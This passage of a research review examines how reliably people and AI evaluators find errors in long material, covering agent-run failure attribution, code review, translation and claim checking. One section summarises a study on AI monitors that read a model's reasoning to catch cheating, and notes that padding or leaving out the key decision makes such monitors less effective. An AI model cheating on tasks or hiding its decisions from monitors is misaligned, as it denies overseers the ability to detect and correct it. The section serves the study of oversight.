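Qi and colleagues also sorted runs from Who&When and another benchmark by length, and found that seven models' average accuracy in naming the decisive step fell as runs got longer. In their main experiment, the results depended heavily on where the runs came from. They gave the full record of each failed run to seven models: GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-235B-A22B. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest average.

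| Source of the runs | Average steps | Decisive step named exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 9 | 46.8% |
| GAIA (general research questions) | 29 | 30.6% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 29 | 52.5% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 52 | 20.7% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 52 | 32.0% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 60 | 19.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 120 | 17.4% |

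Accuracy tends to be lower further down the table, but all seven models did better on the runs from τ²-Bench than on those from GAIA, which have the same average length. Six of the seven even did better on τ²-Bench than on the Who&When runs that were less than a third as long. Up to about 60 steps, the source of the runs seems to matter at least as much as their length. The runs of 120 steps all come from one source, so it is unclear whether the low scores are due to length or to software.

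In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected much longer records of 1,140 failed runs from five sources. The runs averaged 156 steps, and the longest had 728. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to find the root cause of each failure, defined as the earliest step that introduced an uncorrected error relevant to the failure. They compared six methods, one of which put the whole record in a single prompt. Their own method, RCTA, first retrieves suspicious steps and then compares them with earlier instructions.

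| Steps in the run | Whole record in one prompt | RCTA |
|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 21.4% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 6.2% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 2.8% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 0.9% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 1.9% | 23.6% |

With the whole record in one prompt, accuracy fell steeply and then stayed low. Lower odds of guessing correctly can't explain a drop from 21% to 6%, since a guess is right only about 2% of the time in a 50-step run. With RCTA, accuracy fell after the group of shortest runs and then fluctuated, and it was higher on the longest runs than on those of 64 to 129 steps.

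The source of the runs could account for much of the early drop. From a single prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the root cause in 19% of runs from VitaBench and 17% of runs from WebArena, which average fewer than 60 steps. Its accuracy was between 2% and 7% on runs from the other three sources, which average 166 to 287 steps. The shortest group probably consists largely of runs from the two easier sources.

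Zhang, Feng and colleagues also compared runs within each source, which removes this problem. They divided the runs by the number of characters in the record. These are the results with a single prompt:

| Source | Runs | Shortest third | Middle third | Longest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 685 | 10.1% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| VitaBench | 108 | 38.9% | 8.3% | 11.1% |
| WebArena Verified | 177 | 15.3% | 25.4% | 10.2% |
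| SWE-bench Pro | 128 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

TravelPlanner shows the strongest sign of a length effect in this set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on 23 of the 228 shortest records and 3 of the 229 longest, a gap far too large to be chance. All the runs involved the same kind of task, but the longest trips may still have been the hardest to plan. VitaBench shows a similar drop with fewer runs. WebArena doesn't follow the pattern, and on SWE-bench Pro the model did so badly on the short records that it had little room to do worse on the long ones.

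The number of steps after the root cause had no consistent effect on accuracy. On VitaBench, all six methods did best when a medium number of steps followed the root cause. On TravelPlanner, some methods did better with more steps and others did worse. If evaluators lost track of early errors as later steps accumulated, accuracy should have fallen more consistently.

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, also report an irregular pattern, but their groups are too small for firm conclusions. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on part of Who&When. With plain prompting, the model found the decisive step in 18%, 20%, 10% and 27% of runs by automatically assembled teams, from the shortest group to the longest. The percentages imply only 10 or 11 runs per group, and half of the runs were similar in length, at 2,000 to 2,900 tokens.

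In the four groups of longer Magentic-One runs, even the researchers' own method, AgentLocate, found the step in 50%, 17%, 0% and 0% of cases. Each group appears to contain six runs. If AgentLocate's true accuracy on the 12 longest runs were 15%, it would still score zero on them about one time in seven.

Better models find the root cause somewhat more often. On a 200-run sample from LongRCA Bench with equal numbers from each source, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found it in 7.5% of runs with a single prompt, Kimi K3 in 11%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 11.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 17%. These results aren't broken down by length, so they don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol gained mostly on short runs or on long ones.

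### People also disagree about long runs

All these scores depend on labels made by people, who seem to agree less when runs are long.

| Runs | Average steps | Agreement on the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, labelled for TrajDebug | 29 | kappa 0.91 |
| Traverse | about 31 | kappa 0.73 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, labelled for TrajDebug | 120 | kappa 0.67 |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 | 40% of pairs |

Annotators rarely agree by chance when they have so many steps to choose from, so kappa is close to the plain share of matching answers and the rows are roughly comparable. As in the tests of AI judges, the tasks and instructions also differ, which weakens the comparison. For Traverse, annotators also had to agree on whether a run contained a mistake at all (kappa 0.77), and the researchers discarded the few runs on which a third annotator couldn't resolve a disagreement.

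Annotators in LongRCA Bench agreed 40% of the time, and most of their disagreements were large, with 38% of the 310 pairs of annotations more than 20 steps apart. If two annotators each find the true step with probability a, and never agree on a wrong one, they match with probability a², so 40% agreement implies that a typical annotator is right about 63% of the time. That is well above the accuracy of any of the AI judges, but far from perfect. Two experts settled the disagreements, and a final check covered every run, which should have improved the answer key by an unknown amount.

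If the answer key is less accurate for long runs, every judge's score on them will be lower. Suppose the key is right for 90% of short runs and 65% of long ones. A judge who identifies the true step 30% of the time, regardless of length, would score about 27% on the short runs and 20% on the long ones, even though length had no effect on the judge's accuracy.

Haste may be one reason people disagree. The three experts who annotated Who&When spent 84 hours on 184 runs, or roughly 75 seconds per step. Annotators for LongRCA Bench typically took 30 to 40 minutes per run, which is about 13 seconds per step at the average length. They also had activity summaries, written by a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, to help them navigate the runs. The summaries did not suggest a root cause, but annotators may have looked less closely at steps that a summary left out.

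People also had information that the AI judges lacked. Annotators for LongRCA Bench saw how an automatic check had graded the outcome. Annotators for the science part of Traverse saw the correct answer, along with suggestions from an AI judge that the researchers told them to verify. This extra information could explain some of the gap between people and models.

### Summaries and papers

For long documents, the results depend heavily on what the evaluator has to judge. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports near-zero agreement between AI evaluators and people on how well summaries covered reports of about 27,000 words. To notice a gap in coverage, an evaluator has to know what was important in the report and see that the summary leaves it out. Because only the source reports were long, the result provides little evidence about how well evaluators check long outputs.

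*MMReview* (2025), a benchmark for AI peer review, found that models gave longer papers higher scores. The translation evaluators in the controlled tests gave longer texts lower scores when they added up penalties, because they reported more errors in them. A model that gives one overall score may be rewarding apparent thoroughness, like the judge that gave a high mark to a long answer about catalysts that barely addressed the question. Longer papers might also be better on average. The higher scores show that anyone who relies on them could miss errors in a long paper, but not that the model itself overlooked more errors.

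### When longer reasoning helps a monitor

More text can also make a problem easier to spot. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied how well an AI monitor can read another model's reasoning and predict its behavior, such as whether it cheated on a task. Across a range of reasoning models, longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. They also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could perform about as well as a larger model reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, though it needed more computation.

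This is consistent with the DeltaBench results because a critic model has to find every faulty section, while a monitor needs to notice only one sign of misconduct. A longer output gives the monitor more chances to do so, even though it also gives a critic more faults to miss. If a monitor notices each sign 20% of the time, independently, it has a 20% chance of catching a model that reveals its plan once and a 67% chance of catching one that reveals it five times.

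The advantage depends on what the additional text contains. A model that thinks longer about how to cheat will probably leave more evidence, while one that pads its reasoning with harmless remarks will only make the evidence harder to find. The advantage also depends on the model writing down what it is doing, because a 200-step record helps a monitor very little if the model never mentions the decision that matters.

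Guan and colleagues found that giving a weak monitor more computation also improved its results, and that the improvement was larger when the monitor could read the reasoning as well as the actions. This resembles the effect of review rate on people, in that a longer record is more useful to a reviewer who has enough time to use it.

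## Whether splitting the work helps human reviewers

If people miss more errors in long work, giving them shorter pieces is an obvious remedy. The best-known version of this advice is SmartBear's limit of 200 to 400 lines per review, but the Cisco records it is based on can't show that the advice works. A direct test would give some reviewers a whole change and others the same change in parts.

### One code change or two

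di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, ran such a test with 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. The participants first got to know JPacman, an arcade game of about 3,000 lines of Java, by adding three features to it. They then reviewed a change of about 100 lines across seven files. The change did two separate jobs: it programmed the behaviour of one of the player's enemies, and it moved code that all the enemies used into one shared place. The researchers had planted three defects in it.

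Half the participants received everything as one pull request, and the other half received two, one for each job. The researchers assigned people at random, after balancing the groups for experience and knowledge of the game, and set no time limit.

| | One pull request (14 people) | Two pull requests (14 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) | 0.6 |
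| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time (minutes) | 14.2 | 13.4 | 0.66 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect.

Splitting did not help people find more defects, but 28 people are too few to rule out a useful gain. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the averages and their spread, runs from about 27 percentage points fewer defects found to about 13 points more. A gain as large as the 24-point gap between small and large changes in the experiment by Baum and colleagues looks unlikely for this change, but a gain of 10 points is quite possible, and so is a loss. Di Biase and colleagues nevertheless recommend splitting, partly because they saw no harm from it. Only one person found the third defect, so the result depends almost entirely on the other two.

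The drop in false alarms is also less certain than it looks. The published figures imply that six people in one group and one in the other each raised a single false alarm. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.08. The researchers also compared several outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons.

The drop has a plausible reason, though. Screen recordings showed that people with the split change looked at more of the surrounding code. They found 13 of their 17 defects after looking at such code, compared with 12 of 20 in the other group. One false alarm came from a reviewer who thought that only one class (a unit of Java code) used a certain method. Opening the related classes would have shown that others used it too. However, the researcher who classified the reviewers' steps could see which version each person had, which may have influenced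 the classification.

Both groups read at about the same pace, roughly 420 lines an hour for the single change and 450 for the split one, so the random-search formula predicts no gain from splitting. Smaller pieces might still help if they lead reviewers to slow down, but these reviewers didn't. The whole change was also well under SmartBear's limit, so the experiment is a better test of separating unrelated jobs than of shortening a long review.

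An earlier study by Tao and Kim (2015) had more encouraging results. They developed a method for separating mixed changes automatically and tested it with students. Di Biase and colleagues, who regard this evaluation as preliminary, report that the students did better on review tasks when the changes were separated and took about as long. Tao and Kim compared the same people under both conditions, which removes differences in ability but lets people learn from one task to the next. Performance on review tasks is also a broader measure than finding planted defects, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

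### Reordering the files

Many developers would like review tools to present files in an order other than alphabetical. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, only 10% of 1,355 developers considered alphabetical order the best, and 64% worried that it might make them miss bugs. About two-thirds wanted tools to group files that depend on each other or let them choose the order.

Reordering doesn't give reviewers any more time, so it may mostly shift their attention from some code to other code. In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, people found 52% of the two defects when the file with the corner-case defect came first and the one with the missing break came last. With the files swapped, they found 44%. The difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it is best to put code that takes careful reading first, but someone has to know in advance which code that is. Baum and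 colleagues found no clear gain from an order that was good according to their theory.

Reviewers did find more defects with one kind of reordering. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a controlled experiment on whether to start with the tests (code that checks the program) or with the program itself. People who read the tests first found more defects in the tests and the same share of defects in the program. Starting with the tests therefore seems to help without any drawback, although users will encounter only the defects in the program.

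### Checklists, roles and breaks

A checklist divides a review by type of error instead of by place. It also tells reviewers what to look for, which may help even without a list, so *Less is More* (2022) compared a security checklist with a simple instruction to look for security problems. The study also tested a checklist tailored to the code, in case irrelevant items make reviewers worse. The instruction made developers much more likely to find a vulnerability, and neither checklist clearly improved on it. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) compared reviewers with a checklist to reviewers who read in their own way, and found no significant difference in defects found, time or false alarms.

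Assigned roles divide the work further by having each reviewer look for one type of error and leave the rest to others. This could make each search easier, but if the person responsible for security misses a flaw, nobody else is looking for it. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) suggests that many practitioners avoid such methods because of this risk. The experiment divided reviewers into separate teams but gave them no special roles, so it did not test whether roles help.

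The evidence on breaks comes mostly from the screening studies described earlier. Breaks did not clearly raise the share of cancers that English mammogram readers found, and shorter stints did not help airport screeners spot more fake weapons. Breaks may matter more after many hours of work, since trainee radiologists' reports had more major discrepancies at the end of long shifts. But those figures don't show whether a break would have helped, and a code reviewer an hour into work is in a different position from a radiologist at the end of a night shift.

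### A second reader

A second reader doubles the time people spend checking the work, though the work stays the same length. If each reader independently finds 40% of the errors, two will find 64% between them and four will find 87%. They will find fewer if some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

Porter and colleagues tested this on a real product at Lucent Technologies, a compiler for programmers of telephone switches. Over 18 months, they randomly assigned different team arrangements to 88 inspections of new code, which covered about 300 lines on average. Some code had one team of one, two or four reviewers, and some had two separate teams of one or two. They drew the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. The reviewers read the code alone, then met to agree on a list of defects.

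The researchers couldn't count the defects that everyone missed, so they compared the number found per 1,000 lines of code. This measure is fairer here than in the Cisco records because the code was randomly assigned to the arrangements. They counted only defects that affected what the program did or how efficiently it ran, which made up 18% of the issues recorded at meetings. Another 60% concerned style or readability, and 22% were false alarms.

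Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two. Splitting a group in half made no difference: two people working separately found about as many defects as a team of two, and two teams of two found about as many as a team of four.

The poor result for single reviewers rests on only seven inspections, because the researchers dropped that arrangement when it performed badly. They also used a 10% significance level instead of the usual 5%. Timing probably doesn't explain the result, since people worked alone early in the project, when inspections found more defects.

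It is harder to explain why four reviewers did no better than two. Reviewers seldom found the same defect while reading alone, so each additional reviewer should have found new ones. Porter and colleagues point out that larger teams rejected more of the reported issues at their meetings, and some of those may have been real defects. If so, a company could benefit more from extra reviewers by checking each reported issue individually than by asking a group to agree. Chance may also have hidden a modest gain, because teams of four did only 13 inspections and the code varied in quality.

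The median inspection took 22 person-hours per 1,000 lines, and inspections with more reviewers took more person-hours. In the most disruptive arrangement, the author had to repair the defects that one pair of reviewers had found before another pair started. The median wait until the final meeting was then 20 working days, about twice as long as usual, with no clear improvement in the number of defects found.

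The spreadsheet experiment also supports using extra reviewers, since groups of three found more errors than individuals. Neither study shows that a second reader must not know what the first one said. In an experiment that Fregnan and colleagues describe, showing reviewers an existing comment about a bug didn't lead them to focus on similar bugs and overlook other kinds.

### Rating a summary clause by clause

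For prose, researchers have mostly split the judgment into smaller ones and left the text whole. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) studied how people check summaries against their sources. The 120 summaries, of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, averaged a little over 200 words, and their sources ran to several thousand. In one method, three people each gave a whole summary a single score for accuracy. In the other, three people judged whether the source supported each clause, and the score was the percentage of supported clauses.

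The table shows how much the three people's scores for the same summary varied, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

| | One score for the summary | A verdict on each clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

People agreed much more when they judged clauses, but that doesn't mean they caught more errors. Some of the added agreement comes from averaging. If a summary has 20 clauses and each person misjudges a random 10% of them, their scores will vary by only about 7 points. If their only mistake is to overlook the same false clause, their scores won't vary at all. Different people also judged the stories under the two methods, so the method wasn't the only thing that changed.

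Krishna and colleagues also calculated the effect of having people judge only a random half of the clauses. The summaries ranked in much the same order as they did with full scores, with a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. The variation between people rose by 30% to 40%. Checking half of the clauses is a sensible way to reduce the work of measuring how accurate a summarising system is, but it is a worse way to find errors. If a summary has one false clause, a person who checks half of the clauses has a one in two chance of skipping it. Even if three people each check a different random half, as in this calculation, there is a one in eight chance that all of them skip it. Krishna and colleagues warn that sampling may not work well when errors are rare.

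The researchers did measure error detection in a separate test, in which people judged 50 clauses with planted errors and 50 without. People got 93% of the verdicts right with no help and 92% when the researchers highlighted relevant sentences in the source. People are evidently good at checking a claim once someone has pointed to it. But nobody in this test had to find errors in a whole summary, so it doesn't show how much dividing the summary into clauses helped.

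The highlights saved time only at first. With the best highlights, which the researchers chose by hand, people took a median of 60 seconds on each of the first five clauses instead of 116. Over all the clauses, the times were almost the same, because people had learned the story. Most respondents to a later questionnaire said that highlights could not replace reading the whole source.

### Translations with and without their context

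A translated sentence can look correct on its own but be wrong given the sentence before it. For example, if "It was broken" follows a sentence about a car, the French translation needs a feminine pronoun. A reviewer who sees only the second sentence can't tell whether a masculine pronoun is wrong.

In *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation*, Castilho (2021) examines such misjudgments of isolated sentences, along with evaluators' effort and agreement. In *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project*, Castilho (2021) reports two rounds of tests. In the first, professional translators scored 500 random sentences one at a time and another 500 as part of whole documents, with one score per document. They found whole documents much more tiring and errors harder to spot in them. In the second, eight translators scored 513 sentences from 14 short documents, either in random order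 or with the full text available. This time, the translators preferred having the full text. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 6 (very easy), they rated spotting errors at 5.1 with the text and 4.5 without it.

However, the translators agreed less about whether a sentence contained an error when they had the full text. Agreement was 0.22 instead of 0.29 in one set of documents and 0.15 instead of 0.27 in the other, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Perhaps some translators used the context to find errors that others missed, or they differed about how much a clumsy link between sentences matters. Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues (2021), in *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs*, compared two evaluation campaigns and found that showing the entire document improved agreement on document scores but also took considerably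 more time.

The largest of these tests counted the errors that people marked. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, asked 10 professional translators to make 18,420 judgments of English-to-Korean translations. The translators saw each segment (a sentence or paragraph) alone, in its own document, or in a mixed document. The mixed documents combined segments from different translation systems, so terms, names and the level of formality could change within a document.

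| | Segment alone | Own document | Mixed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Major errors marked per segment | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Time per segment (seconds) | 76 | 61 | 56 |

When translators saw segments alone, they reported practically no more errors and took about a quarter more time than when they saw them in their document. AI models in the experiment by Domhan and Zhu, by contrast, reported far fewer errors when they judged longer texts. But the translators still gave a separate verdict on each segment when they could see the document, whereas the models had to produce one list for the whole text. This suggests that asking for separate verdicts may matter more than hiding the rest of the text, at least for local errors. These results count reported errors, though, some of which may have been false alarms.

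The translators also marked hardly any more errors in the mixed documents than in the consistent ones. The difference was noticeable, since three people who compared matched passages in a separate check picked the consistent one 87% of the time. Kim and colleagues blame the scoring method, which has no place to record a problem that belongs to the whole document rather than to one segment. An inconsistency is also easier to notice when someone asks about it and shows a consistent version alongside. Either way, keeping the whole document on the screen is not enough to get cross-chunk errors reported, and someone has to ask reviewers for them.

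### Shortening a patient's record

Shortening the material, unlike splitting it, reduces the total amount the reviewer has to read. In *Scalable and interpretable alternative to chart review for phenotype evaluation*, Ostropolets, Hripcsak and colleagues (2023) tested KEEPER, a system that turns a patient's record into a short structured profile. For suspected appendicitis, the profile lists relevant symptoms, earlier illnesses, test results, treatments and competing diagnoses, all taken from coded data rather than doctors' written notes.

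Four clinicians judged whether patients really had a condition, with 20 patients for each of four conditions. Two clinicians judged each patient twice, once from the full chart and once from the profile, at least a week apart.

| | Full chart | KEEPER profile |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for 20 patients (minutes) | 67 | 30 |
| Judgments that matched the reference answer | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| Patients on whom both clinicians agreed | 76.3% | 91.2% |

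Clinicians worked more than twice as fast with the profiles, and their accuracy was about the same, differing by two judgments out of 160. The time doesn't include choosing which codes to extract for each condition, which is worthwhile only if there are many patients to review.

The mistakes were different, however. With full charts, clinicians overlooked old entries buried in the record, such as an asthma diagnosis that should have ruled out another lung disease. With profiles, the deciding fact was sometimes missing, such as a laboratory report on a removed appendix, so more careful reading would not have helped. The reference answers came from a detailed review of full charts and coded data, so the answers and the clinicians' judgments could have shared mistakes that doctors tend to make with any chart.

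The clinicians were answering one known question about each patient. An auditor looking for any error in a patient's care can't know in advance which facts will matter, so the record is harder to shorten safely. Ostropolets and colleagues didn't test open-ended audits, so their results don't justify replacing full charts in them.

### Which methods find more errors

The best-supported way to find more errors is to add a second reader, which helps by adding review time, not by dividing the work. The evidence on using more than two readers conflicts. Reading the tests first seems to help reviewers find defects in the tests, and telling reviewers directly to look for one type of error can help them find it.

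Among the other methods, splitting a mixed code change may reduce false alarms, KEEPER saves time, and judging clauses makes people's scores more consistent. None of these results shows that reviewers find a larger share of the errors.

None of these experiments split a change of thousands of lines or a report of a hundred pages, where splitting should matter most. The evidence for splitting work that long is still indirect. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers read the small change much more slowly than the large ones and found a larger share of its defects. A team that splits a 2,000-line change into ten parts but still allows only an hour for all of them has little reason to expect the same benefit.

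## Whether splitting the work helps AI evaluators

Splitting a long review seems to help people mainly if they spend more time on it. Splitting could also help a language model that keeps its lists of errors short, because the model writes a new list in every call. This could work even if the model sees the whole text each time.

### One sentence at a time, with the whole text in view

Domhan and Zhu tested this approach, which they call focus sentence prompting. The evaluator receives the full source document, the full translation and one sentence from the translation, with instructions to use the documents as context but report errors only in that sentence. For each error, it quotes the faulty words, explains the problem, and chooses a category and a severity. Each sentence in the translation gets a separate call with the same documents. The evaluator must find the matching source passage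 itself, so nobody needs to pair up the sentences beforehand.

With this method, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and GPT-4o all reported a steadier number of errors per document as the inputs grew from about 100 tokens to 2,700, and GPT-4o's count was especially stable. The models' rankings of translation systems also held up better on long inputs, and their annotations matched people's more closely. The closer match is the most reassuring result, because a model could keep its error count steady by reporting errors that don't exist, but that would make the match worse.

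Adding a few worked examples of about the right length to the prompt hardly helped, but fine-tuning GPT-4o did. For the training data, Domhan and Zhu joined segments from an earlier set of human annotations into longer texts, which gave them 35,472 examples of single segments, 6,530 of documents and 1,305 of five documents together. The fine-tuned model's rankings stayed accurate on long texts. Its error counts also became steadier, even for language pairs other than English to German, the only pair in both the training and the test data. Training therefore seems able to change the model's tendency to write short error lists.

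Focus sentence prompting does not check whether the translator left out a whole sentence, because each call starts from a sentence that is in the translation. Domhan and Zhu recommend fine-tuning where possible for this reason. Another option, which they did not test, would be to add a call that checks only for missing content.

The method also makes the model process the same text many times. A group of five documents contains about 25 segments and 2,713 tokens on average, so checking it segment by segment takes 25 calls and about 68,000 tokens of input. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the input, because there are twice as many calls and each is twice as long. Prompt caching reduces the cost because the provider stores the processed text and reuses it in later calls.

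Seeing the whole document should help the model catch errors that depend on context, but Domhan and Zhu's results don't show by how much.

### Checking claim by claim

Fact-checkers usually divide a text into claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model rewrites each sentence as a list of separate claims. A search tool looks for evidence on each claim, for instance in Wikipedia, and a verifier labels the claim as supported or not. The last step combines the labels into a judgment of the whole text.

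*CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence reporting that a prime minister announced a stimulus and that unemployment fell to 3.8%. There may be no single article that covers both facts, so it is easier to find evidence for each one separately.

*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) recounts that by 2024 researchers had found limits to splitting texts into separate claims. Splitting helped weak verifiers more than strong ones because it gave them simpler claims to judge. Very fine splitting could also inflate a text's score. If a biography wrongly says that a chemist won a Nobel Prize, the list of claims may also include that she was a chemist and that she was a person. Both are true, so they raise the share of supported claims without making the biography more accurate.

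Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested when splitting helps. They split 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five news events into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim and highlighted the evidence for the label. Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false, except those that the evidence couldn't settle. The table shows the average of its F1 scores for true and false rumours.

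| What Qwen3-14B received with the rumour | F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, without splitting | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence and the correct verdict | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence but no verdict | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence and Qwen3-14B's verdict | 0.596 |
| Sub-claims, each with all the evidence and the correct verdict | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims, each with all the evidence and Qwen3-14B's verdict | 0.434 |

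The best result required people to pick the evidence for every sub-claim and supply the correct verdict, which is most of a fact-checker's job. Without the verdicts, the model did slightly worse than when claims weren't split. With its own verdicts and well-matched evidence, it may have done a little better, but those results seem to come from only about 55 rumours and varied from run to run.

When the model was given unsorted evidence and its own verdicts on the sub-claims, it did far worse than when the rumour wasn't split. It recognised only 31% of the false sub-claims, and only 28% of the sub-claims it called false were actually false. Giving it these verdicts as established facts probably misled it about the whole rumour.

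Akhter and colleagues suggest that a verifier does less damage by abstaining than by guessing. They tested a small neural network that labelled 35% of sub-claims "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen3-14B. The network was worse than Qwen3-14B at judging sub-claims, but with well-matched evidence, its verdicts led to almost the same F1 on whole rumours (0.584). The scores from its verdicts varied so much between runs that this is only weak evidence for abstaining.

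Splitting also lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on 1,181 claims from another collection, MMM-Fact. The prompt repeated all the evidence after each sub-claim, which made the input longer, and the model still gave only one verdict, whereas in focus sentence prompting it gives a separate answer for each part. The result is a good reason not to use the prompt layout tested on MMM-Fact, but it is weak evidence about checking claims in separate calls.

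Bad splitting can introduce errors. *CREDENCE* warns that when a language model repairs its own list of claims, it can create new compound claims while fixing old ones. A verifier that gives a single label to a half-true claim may hide the false half. A claim can also lose its context, as when "sales rose in Norway" becomes "sales rose", which could be false even if the original was true. Any claim left off the list doesn't get checked.

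A list of claims can help reveal omissions if the evaluator also lists what the text should contain. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) does this for AI systems that search for evidence and reason about it. Its method, GraphRail, breaks the question's requirements, the evidence and the reasoning into structured claims. It then checks whether the evidence covers the question, whether the reasoning addresses the question, and whether the evidence supports the reasoning. On three sets of questions that require several facts, GraphRail found a larger share of the errors than language models that wrote out their judgments.

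### Tracing an error through an agent's run

Judging each step of an agent's run separately can help a great deal, even though a step may look fine on its own but rely on an earlier mistake. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 148 runs in which people had marked 841 errors. They compared giving the model the whole record in a single call with using it in their own system, which judges each step separately, sometimes with neighbouring steps as context, and adds some checks of the run as a whole.

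| | Whole record in one call | Separate steps plus whole-run checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks: flagged steps that contained an error | 29% | 82% |
| Software tasks: flagged steps that contained an error | 7% | 86% |
| Research tasks: F1 for types of error | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Software tasks: F1 for types of error | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Madvil and colleagues call the measure in the top two rows localization accuracy, but it is precision, so an evaluator that flagged only the most obvious errors could score highly and still miss most of the rest. F1, which falls when an evaluator misses errors, improved less. On software tasks, GPT-5.4 in a single call was much better at naming the types of error in a run than at locating them. For 23% of the software runs, the whole record didn't fit in its context window, and the researchers left those runs out of its score.

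Madvil and colleagues report that their system's precision held steady as runs got longer, while every earlier method they compared either became much less precise or failed outright. This suggests that separate verdicts help a model point to the right steps. They work for Deepchecks, which has a commercial interest in the system, so an independent comparison would be useful.

One example shows why the whole-run checks are needed. An agent had to get two figures from a YouTube video but invented them. The step-by-step checks caught the invented figures and a badly formatted tool call. They missed that the agent had failed to retrieve relevant evidence and kept repeating failed attempts. The whole-run checks caught both of those problems and the invented figures but missed the formatting error.

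*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents DRIFT, a system that organises the review around claims instead of steps. DRIFT reads the whole run and lists the agent's claims, where the agent starts to rely on each one, and which later steps reuse it. It then checks each important claim against the evidence in the run and marks the steps that rely on unsupported or contradicted claims. DRIFT doesn't count a guess as an error if the agent later drops it.

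In tests with several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, DRIFT improved accuracy in finding errors by up to 30 percentage points. The runs had only about 12 segments on average, so the result is weak evidence about very long ones. Language models proposed possible errors before the human experts decided on the final labels, so the labels may favour errors that models tend to notice.

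DeFA, which Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Defa*, combines chunking with a map of how steps depend on each other. It works as follows:

1. It links related steps, such as a request for a web page and the page that came back.
2. It divides a long run into segments. When it examines one segment, it sees that segment in full and summaries of the others.
3. It marks where later steps use earlier information, then lists steps that might be mistakes.
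4. It traces where each possible mistake came from and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected it.
5. A final call compares the candidates and picks the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run.

On the 184 failed runs in Who&When, DeFA with GLM-5.2 named the exact step in 52.7% of cases. The same model got 17.9% when given the whole record in one call, and the best other method got 43.5%. DeFA averaged 8.7 calls per run.

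DeFA's accuracy still drops on long runs. It was 45.8% on runs of 11 to 32 steps (which implies 11 of 24 correct) and 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130 steps (5 of 29). On the runs of 11 to 32 steps, it beat the next-best method by 12.5 points, or three runs. DeFA led in every length group, but the two long-run groups are too small to show how large its lead would be on other long runs.

DeFA's advantage over a single call nearly disappears if the answer only has to be within three steps of the mistake. With GLM-5.2, DeFA came that close in 71.7% of runs and a single call in 68.5%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single call did better, at 72.8% to DeFA's 69.0%. Most runs have at most ten steps, so getting within three is fairly easy. Still, an engineer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may gain little from DeFA.

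DeFA benefits both from splitting the work into segments and from links that show how mistakes spread. Without the segments, its exact accuracy with GLM-5.2 fell from 52.7% to 44.6%. When Deng and colleagues kept the segments but left the links out of the final call, accuracy fell to 40.2%. The final call still had the same candidate steps to choose from, so the links must have helped it distinguish causes from consequences.

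### A small model trained to judge every step

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a specialist model with 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. Scout reads the whole run in one call but gives a verdict on every step. Like focus sentence prompting, this approach divides up the questions but still shows the model the whole text.

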